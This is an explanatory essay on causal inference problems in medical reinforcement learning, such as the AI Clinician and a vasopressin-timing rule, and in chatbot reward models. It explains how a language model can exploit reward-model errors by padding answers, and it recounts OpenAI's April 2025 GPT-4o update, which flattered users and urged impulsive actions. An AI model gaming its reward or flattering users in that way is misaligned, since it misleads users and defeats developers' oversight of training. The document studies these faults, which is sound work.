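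Fitted Q-evaluation wastes less data. It estimates Q for the rule under test, so it can join the first day of one patient's stay to the second day of another's if the first patient ended day one in the same state in which the other began day two. But if the patients differed in some way that the state doesn't include, the combined history is one that neither could have had.

### The AI Clinician

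The best-known rule of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It chose doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours, with survival to 90 days as the reward. The paper's main claims were that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was reliably higher on average than that of the clinicians' treatments, and that mortality in a separate group of patients was lowest where the clinicians' doses had matched its recommendations.

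A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team, had shown why the second kind of evidence is weak. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended by a rule they had learned. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the curve had the same shape for a rule that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the doses a rule can recommend are small, so the gap mostly measures how ill the patient was.

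The first claim depends on importance sampling. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) challenged that claim using a separate model trained on 5,366 patients. In most runs, a rule of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same odd result with one of their estimators.

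In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues explained that the no-drug estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate could not have been inflated in the same way, because on average it recommended higher vasopressor doses than the doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a small part of the data.

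These points about the AI Clinician's recommendations are fair, but they don't make the measure reliable. A high score is weak evidence for any treatment rule if the same method can rank giving no treatment above the care that doctors gave.

Komorowski and colleagues also said they had restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. That is reasonable support for one decision, but if patients have a 5% chance of receiving the recommended treatment at each step, only 1 in 8,000 will receive it three times in a row. The average stay had more than 14 steps.

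A further check simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' usual practice. It predicted mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, but this tests only the forecast for usual care. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

The learned rule also depends on how patients are grouped into states. When Gottesman and colleagues re-sorted the same patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting rules agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatments.

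### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first, but they differ on when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied this narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They trained a rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommended either starting vasopressin or waiting.

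The rule, called OVISS after the study, would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37). After adjustment, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

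The researchers set the rewards by hand. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, report a penalty of 20 points for death, a reward of 1 point for a reduction in norepinephrine, and other rewards for changes in blood pressure, blood lactate and organ function. They warn that small rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for death.

OVISS used a discount of 0.99 per hour, so a death 100 hours away counts for only 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 7 points. Eight hourly reductions in norepinephrine, starting now, are together worth slightly more. Vasopressin also raises blood pressure, so doctors who give it can usually cut the norepinephrine, whether or not it improves the patient's chance of survival. A rule trained on these rewards might therefore give vasopressin to nearly everyone.

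The lower odds of death are separate evidence, since Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated them directly. But the result was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or gave every reward the same weight. Equal weights make death count for even less, so Murray and colleagues suggest the opposite test, in which the other rewards together can never outweigh the penalty for death. Murray and colleagues also compare the result with the randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together suggest a much smaller benefit, if any (a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04).

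The E-value was 1.46, so fairly weak confounding could explain the association. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors dealt with it. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Doctors tend to save vasopressin for sicker patients, which should make the drug look harmful and the rule look worse. But Kalimouttou and colleagues note that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff, which would make the rule look better.

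They also ran a negative control, using death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour as the outcome, and found no clear association. This is little reassurance, because a hidden difference in severity would change the risk of death without making deaths more likely to fall in odd-numbered hours.

### Measurements that come after the treatment

Another fault in many of these studies comes from how researchers prepare the data. Hospital staff record events at irregular times, so researchers usually cut each stay into equal windows. They average the measurements in a window to get the state, add up the treatments in the same window to get the action, and pair the two.

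Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at eight o'clock. A doctor starts a vasopressor at nine, and from ten until noon the pressure is 75. The average for the window is about 65, a normal target. In the training data, the doctor appears to have given the drug to a patient whose pressure was already acceptable, but the drug produced that pressure.

Shengpu Tang and colleagues examined this error in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers they checked on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own earlier work. Rules trained on the misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations, such rules left mortality unchanged, while rules trained on correctly aligned data lowered it by 8–10%. If the test data have the same misalignment, the usual evaluation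 does not reveal the problem.

The remedy is to shift the treatments by one step, pairing each window's measurements with the treatment in the next window. In the example, this would pair the average pressure from four to eight o'clock with the drug given at nine.

Pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous time window stops later measurements from explaining earlier treatment, but it can make a reading that prompted a treatment look like a result of it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. When staff changed the dose after a high glucose reading, they typically did so within about 14 minutes, so the reading and the change usually fell in the same window. The dose then appears to respond to the previous window's glucose, and the high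 reading appears to be a result of the insulin. This happened to more than 70% of these reading-and-dose pairs, and more often with longer windows.

Frost and colleagues then ran a trial on simulated patients, where they could measure how well each rule actually worked. They used 30 virtual people with type 1 diabetes and replaced the clinician with a competent but imperfect program that adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of up to two hours. They trained three algorithms on the program's decisions, using either the original times or fixed intervals of 10 minutes, two hours or four hours. They then tested the resulting rules on virtual patients not used in training.

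The two algorithms designed to outperform the clinician clearly did so when trained on the original times. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and their performance was up to 60% lower than with the original times. Yet fitted Q-evaluation on the windowed data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the rules achieved. The size of the loss may differ in real hospitals, because the simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

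Shorter time steps may help. Sun and Tang, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours instead of the usual four. Frost and colleagues prefer to keep the original times and use a version of reinforcement learning that allows for unequal gaps between them.

### Better methods and the confounding that remains

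Supporters of offline reinforcement learning regard most of these failures as fixable. Many now use conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the data. According to *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, this is meant to keep the estimate below the rule's true value, so that the algorithm does not favor untried treatments. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) also carefully tune how they define the states and split the data repeatedly, so that a rule does not depend on one favorable split. Testing at other hospitals, as OVISS did, guards against rules that depend on the peculiarities of one hospital.

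A study can adopt several of these improvements and still be unconvincing. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied conservative Q-learning to steroid doses. They trained it on 3,070 patients from one hospital's database and tested it on 372 from another. In the first group, fitted Q-evaluation estimated a value of 1.94 for the learned rule and 1.84 for the clinicians.

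The clinicians' figure looks too high given the records. A death counted as −1 and survival as +1, and 38.6% of these patients died, so the clinicians' average should be about 0.23. The study also tried a version with small rewards for better organ function and blood sugar, but these could add at most 0.15 a day, which over a full week would raise the average to only about 1.3. The evaluation therefore overstates the value of ordinary care by at least 0.5, so it is not a good way to detect an improvement of 0.10.

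The learned rule also recommended steroids less often than doctors gave them. But the study excluded everyone with no record of receiving steroids, so it had no data on patients who went without them throughout.

Sceptics think the deeper problem is that the records or the model fail to capture how ill patients were. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs to prevent clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. A learned rule appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points on a reward based mainly on disability after three months. The apparent gain was small but statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

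Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from information that predates treatment and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. If the evaluation had been sound, the subtraction should not have changed the gain, because both rules apply to the same patients and so lose the same amount on average. The most likely explanation is that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, even though severity was in the data. Importance sampling was not a workable replacement, because its estimate would have been based on the equivalent of about 94 patients.

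Rhee also reports an E-value of 18 for the original result. The calculation used the gain divided by its standard error, so the high value mainly reflects statistical significance, not how strong confounding would have to be to explain the gain.

Testing at more hospitals would not settle the matter, because doctors everywhere may respond to the same unrecorded signs.

### Bounds on a rule's value

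Manski's approach of reporting a range also works for a rule's value, but without assumptions the range is too wide to be useful. In the example with 10,000 patients, 10 received treatment that matched the rule throughout, and 2 of them died. The other 9,990 might all have lived or all have died under the rule, so its death rate could be anything from 0.02% to 99.92%.

Assuming a limit on the strength of the confounding narrows the range of possible death rates. Suppose an unrecorded factor can multiply or divide a doctor's odds of matching the rule by at most 1.2 at each step. The true chance of a match is then between 45.5% and 54.5%, instead of exactly 50%, so a matching patient's weight for that step is between 1.83 and 2.2. Over 10 steps, the weight is between 1.83¹⁰ and 2.2¹⁰, or roughly 430 and 2,660. The lowest possible death rate comes from giving the 2 patients who died the smallest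 weight and the 8 survivors the largest, and the highest comes from the reverse.

| Decisions that the hidden factor affects | Estimated death rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 20% | 17% to 23% |
| All 10 | 20% | 4% to 61% |

Confounding that hardly matters for one decision can therefore make the estimate for a long sequence almost worthless. This range also doesn't include the error due to chance, which is large with 10 patients. Bounds are more useful for short sequences, or for rules that change only one decision and leave the rest to doctors. The death rate under the doctors' own care is known, so a hospital can check whether the rule's worst-case death rate is still lower.

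Conservative Q-learning aims for a low estimate of value to allow for treatments that are rare in the data. It doesn't account for unrecorded reasons why clinicians chose the common treatments, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound when there is hidden confounding.

### Tests on patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five tested their rules only on past records, and two used simulators. Only three went on to a prospective trial in people, for type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery. The diabetes study was a proof of concept and the incontinence study a pilot, so neither could show whether a learned rule gives better results than good ordinary care. None of the 50 tested a sepsis rule on patients, with or without randomisation.

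One randomised trial addresses part of what OVISS recommends. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a comparison of two fixed thresholds, in which hospitals start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. If the lower threshold saves lives, the result will support starting vasopressin earlier, but doctors can follow a fixed threshold without machine learning. To justify the learned rule, a trial would have to randomise patients or hospitals between the rule and an early fixed threshold, and find that fewer patients die with the rule.

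## Do reward models trained on recorded preferences have the same fault?

A badly chosen reward can spoil a learned rule even if the data have no confounding, as the hand-set rewards in the vasopressin study may have done. Chatbot developers face the same risk because they train language models to produce responses that people will prefer, and infer those preferences from past choices and ratings. A rating may be a poor measure of what matters, or it may depend on who happened to rate which response. A case from US healthcare shows the difference between these two faults.

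### When spending stands in for need

US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its users took high costs as a sign of great need.

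The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

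Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the software therefore underestimated their needs. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They had more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Using predicted costs to decide who gets help could therefore direct it to the wrong people, even if the predictions were perfect.

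Randomisation would not solve this problem. Suppose a programme prevents one hospital stay for every 10 patients in each of two equally ill groups, but a stay costs $20,000 in one group and $12,000 in the other, where patients get less care. A perfect trial that measured only spending would find savings of $2,000 and $1,200 per patient. A hospital relying on those figures would favour the group that already gets more care, although the programme helps both groups equally.

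Confounding can occur even when the recorded outcome is the right one, as in the example hospital, which recorded deaths. A project can also have both confounding and the wrong outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would benefit most from extra help is a causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. Predicting illness instead of cost would measure need better, but would not test that assumption.

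### How a reward model turns choices into scores

To build a reward model, developers typically show people two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The model learns from many such choices to score any response. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

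P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person prefers A. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training looks for the scores that minimise

loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)).

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 points to every response to a prompt would not change it.

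A reward model's loss, like the loss for the X-ray models, falls whenever the model uses a feature that helps predict the label, whether or not people care about that feature.

### Why optimisation magnifies a small error

Suppose people care only about how many correct points a response makes, and each is worth one unit of reward. In the recorded responses, every point takes 100 words, so a response with three points always has 300 words. A reward model could give one unit per point, one unit per 100 words, or half a unit per point plus half a unit per 100 words. All of these produce the same scores on the recorded responses, so they have the same loss.

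Suppose training happens to split the credit equally, and there are only four correct points to make about some question.

| Response | Correct points | Words | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical recorded response | 2 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Best response | 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Padded response | 4 | 2,000 | 4 | 12 |
| Padded response with nothing correct | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 10 |

On held-out pairs from the same records, the reward model is as accurate as one that counts only correct points. But a language model trained to maximise the score soon runs out of correct points to make, and it can keep raising the score by adding words. The worthless response in the bottom row scores six higher than the best response, so the reward model predicts that 99.8% of people would prefer it.

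A much smaller error would still cause padding. If the reward model gave 0.9 units per correct point and 0.1 per 100 words, the padded response with four correct points would score 5.6, and the best response would score 4. A response with no correct points would need more than 4,000 words to beat the best one.

Optimising a language model against a reward model produces the cases where the reward model's errors are largest, whereas an ordinary prediction model is applied to the cases it is given. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but the penalty does not correct the reward model's wrong scores.

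### Responses as treatments

The length example is a failure of overlap, because the records contain no long responses with few correct points. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the whole problem in terms of treatments and outcomes. The treatment is the prompt and the two responses a person sees, and the outcome is the person's choice. Each person has a potential choice for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the records contain only the choices they made.

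Learning those potential choices from the records requires the same assumptions as for any other treatment. The texts people see must be unrelated to their potential choices (unconfoundedness), and every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing (overlap).

Overlap cannot hold for individual texts, because there are far too many possible texts and most responses appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as accuracy, tone and topic, captures everything about a text that affects people's choices. The records then need to cover the combinations of features rather than every possible text. For example, if questions on professional topics always get formal responses, nobody can learn from the records whether people would like an informal one.

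Unconfoundedness fails when users write the prompts and then judge the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users, receive more technical responses, and also like technical responses more.

In a hypothetical example, half of a chatbot's users are experts, who prefer the more technical of two responses 80% of the time, whatever the topic. The other users prefer it 20% of the time. Experts write 90% of the specialist questions and 10% of the everyday ones.

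| Type of question | Preference for the technical response in the records | Preference if questions went to users at random |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 74% | 50% |
| Everyday | 26% | 50% |

A reward model trained on these records would learn to score technical responses higher on specialist questions, although in this example the topic doesn't affect which style anyone prefers. If a newly diagnosed patient asked about a rare disease, the language model would answer as if to a doctor.

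The 74% figure remains a correct forecast as long as the same kinds of people ask the same kinds of questions. It fails when the mix of users changes, as the first hospital's risk model failed in the second hospital. Random assignment would remove the confounding, but the resulting 50% figure would suit neither group, because experts and other users want different things. To serve both groups, a reward model also needs an input that indicates whether the user is an expert.

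### What happened when the researchers broke the correlations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effects of poor overlap and confounding in separate experiments. In both, they trained small networks on the fixed outputs of Llama-3-8B, an older open-weight language model. The accuracies are therefore low, and the differences between conditions matter more than the absolute values.

The overlap experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with scores for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers replaced the preference labels with their own, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying how strongly the two qualities were correlated in each set. They tested each reward model on similar pairs, and on pairs where one response was more truthful and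 the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs were harder even for the model trained without correlation, so only the further fall from 64.5% to 57.8% is due to the correlation. The fall occurs because correlation leaves fewer pairs in which the two qualities conflict, and only those pairs show which quality matters more. If the differences between responses follow a bell curve, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. That is 50% with no correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback collection is 0.63, so an ordinary reward model trained on it has much the same problem.

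For the confounding experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public Anthropic dataset in which some people judged how helpful responses were and others judged how harmless they were. The two groups also had different prompts, since the people judging harmlessness tried to provoke harmful responses. Other researchers had added artificial labels for how each pair of responses would be judged under the other goal. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the judge's goal matched the type of prompt, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (as in the original data).

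The study compared three designs that all received the judge's goal as an input. The basic model added the goal to the text. A two-headed model processed the text without the goal and then used a separate scoring layer for each goal. The adversarial model added another network that predicted the goal from the processed text, and training pushed the main network to make those predictions fail. The table gives the accuracy for mismatched cases, such as a person who cares about helpfulness judging responses to a provocative prompt.

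| Judge's goal matched the prompt in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial design helped only when the training data contained some mismatched cases. Without any, all three models did little better than guessing. Raising the share of mismatched cases from zero to 10% increased the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, while at 10% the adversarial model was 3 points more accurate than the basic one. This supports the researchers' call for better data collection instead of reliance on new architectures.

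The experiment gave all three models the users' goals, which real chatbot logs rarely state, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge. They propose asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from their history. Without that information, none of these designs can adjust for users' goals as a confounder.

### Editing the answers

Other researchers have proposed causal reward models that focus on features of the response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that adds artificial comparisons to the training data. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

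Crome also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels each pair a tie. In the length example, a 400-word and a 200-word response would both be useless for the new question, but a reward model that gives half a unit of reward per 100 words would predict a 73% preference for the longer one. Because the tie label sets the target at 50%, training reduces the credit for length without anyone having to identify length as the problem beforehand.

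On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response, Crome scored 87.8% with one version of Google's Gemma-2-9B model, while RRM, an earlier method of adding artificial comparisons, scored 82.5%. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. With the Bradley-Terry version of the same model, Crome's lead shrank to 2 points, and it did worse than RRM on the hard chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). Crome was also more robust than RRM when researchers reworded the test items without changing their meaning, doing better on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

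Srivastava and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of several responses, which is a mild form of optimisation. With 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 may share the preferences of the language model that wrote the edits.

Crome is a good remedy for style cues because editing an answer is a real intervention on the text, but it doesn't address confounding by user. Srivastava and colleagues explicitly assume that the link between an answer's important qualities and its true reward would stay the same with a different labeller. The medical example breaks that assumption. The language model that lists the important qualities would have to either include technical detail or leave it out, and either choice would be wrong for half the users.

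### Separating the features inside the model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different method, called CausalRM. It splits the network's internal summary of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. Training limits how much information that part can hold, discourages the other part from containing anything that predicts people's choices, and requires the two parts together to preserve the original summary.

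One test of CausalRM used a planted shortcut. In the training data, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" came before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, it was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, training with the shortcut lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on test pairs from the same source by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points.

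The causal explanation is less convincing than the result. The planted phrase predicts people's choices very well in the training data, so the rule that removes predictive information from the unused part should push the phrase into the part that determines the reward. The improvement more likely comes from limiting the information in that part. InfoRM, an earlier method that uses such a limit without the split, lost only 4.0 points. But the limit alone is not enough for good training. When Yang and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model on mathematics, InfoRM lowered the share of right answers from 66.9% to 48.0%, while an ordinary reward model raised it to 67.8% and CausalRM raised it to 74.0%. This gain doesn't depend on anyone's taste, because mathematical answers are either right or wrong.

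The planted phrase is also very different from flattery. A reward model could learn to ignore a stock opening and still give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

CausalRM has no information about who made each choice. Yang and colleagues trained their dialogue model on the same Anthropic data that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used, in which the judge's goal always matches the type of prompt. This is also true of the dataset's test pairs, so testing on them cannot show whether the model confuses the judge's goal with the type of prompt.

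### Correcting the scores of reasoning steps

Some reward models score each step of a solution so that a program can build several solutions and keep the most promising. These models can give high scores to nonsense. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) show a score of 0.973 for a step that requires a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. They attribute such errors to stylistic features, like familiar phrases, that influence both how steps are written and how annotators rate them.

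Their method breaks the reward model's internal activity into many separate features and looks for those that behave differently in wrong steps with high scores. It then applies the standardisation formula (also called back-door adjustment) to the score:

adjusted score = Σ (score with the feature set to z) × P(z).

Suppose a step scores 0.97 with a suspect feature on and 0.55 with it off, and the feature is on in 20% of all steps. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.55 ≈ 0.63, whether or not the step has the feature.

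This removes the feature's influence, but it is not quite the adjustment an analyst would make with patient records. The scores with the feature on and off come from editing the reward model, not from people's ratings of comparable steps. A feature that is common in high-scoring mistakes could also reflect something relevant, such as a difficult kind of algebra. The scores hardly changed when Song and colleagues edited random features instead. This shows that the chosen features affect the scores, but it doesn't show that they are confounders.

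The table compares the gains. The tests differ, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between rows.

| Method | Test | Without the method | With it | Accounts for who judged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | Choosing the better response on RewardBench | 81.2% | 87.8% | No |
| CausalRM | Choosing the better response in unfamiliar dialogue datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% | No |
| Causal Reward Adjustment | Solving problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 57.3% | 60.2% | No |
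| Adversarial model of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Mismatched cases, with 90% matched in training | 55.9% | 58.9% | Yes, if their goal is recorded |

Ignoring the judge does little harm in mathematics, because a correct proof is correct for everyone, but it matters much more for advice, explanations and tone.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April because the model was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

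The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because this was an early assessment and OpenAI made several changes at once without publishing a test of each one alone.

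Thumbs ratings are more open to confounding than choices between two replies. Suppose users with good news tend to get warm replies and are in a mood to click thumbs-up, while users with broken code get blunt replies and are already annoyed. Warm replies would then earn better ratings even if tone made no difference. When one person compares two replies to the same prompt, their mood is the same for both. Thumbs ratings can also be skewed by selection, because users decide whether to rate a reply.

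But confounding cannot easily explain why OpenAI's checks before the release failed. The company ran A/B tests, which normally assign users to the old or new version at random, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision. If the assignment was random, the tests correctly measured whether people liked the new model in the short term, but that was the wrong outcome to measure, as spending alone would be in a trial of the care programme.

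### A bad target or bad data

On one view, such failures occur mainly because developers optimise the wrong thing. People's immediate approval is a proxy for what helps them, and cleaner data would only give a more accurate measure of that approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, supports this view. It attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says the company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is probably a better target, but it is still a proxy, since people can remain satisfied with advice that harmed them.

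Kobalczyk and van der Schaar put more weight on how developers collect the data. Ideally, they say, developers would assign prompts and responses at random across a representative group of people. They also suggest generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, so that a choice between them shows the effect of that feature. OpenAI's first statement gives this view some support too, because the company said it would change how it collects feedback as well as how it uses it.

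*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) also treats reward model exploitation as a failure of causal inference, and proposes randomly assigned response templates as an instrumental variable. A template that fixes the format would be a poor instrument for estimating the effect of quality, because people may react to the format itself. Random templates would still be useful for measuring that reaction directly.

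An experiment on tone could separate the two explanations for flattery. When users ask a chatbot for comments on their work, the developer would prepare an agreeable reply and a candid one with the same facts, and show each user one of them at random. Every user would rate the reply immediately. Some weeks later, the developer would check a result that matters, such as whether the user had fixed the mistakes in the work.

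Suppose that in the ordinary logs, agreeable replies get a thumbs-up 20 percentage points more often than candid ones. If the gap stays at 20 points after the coin toss, but users who got candid replies fix more of their mistakes, the fault is in the target. If the gap disappears, the ordinary logs were misleading because of who got which reply and who chose to rate it. A fall from 20 points to 12 would mean that 8 points came from how the data were collected and 12 from a real liking for agreeable replies.

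The users in this experiment need to judge replies to their own requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend breaking the link between users and prompts. Giving the requests to strangers would do that, but a stranger has no reason to feel flattered by praise for someone else's work. If agreeable replies then got lower ratings, the drop could come from removing either the confounding or the flattery. Exchanging prompts between experts and other users would work much better for the medical example, where the question is who likes technical language.
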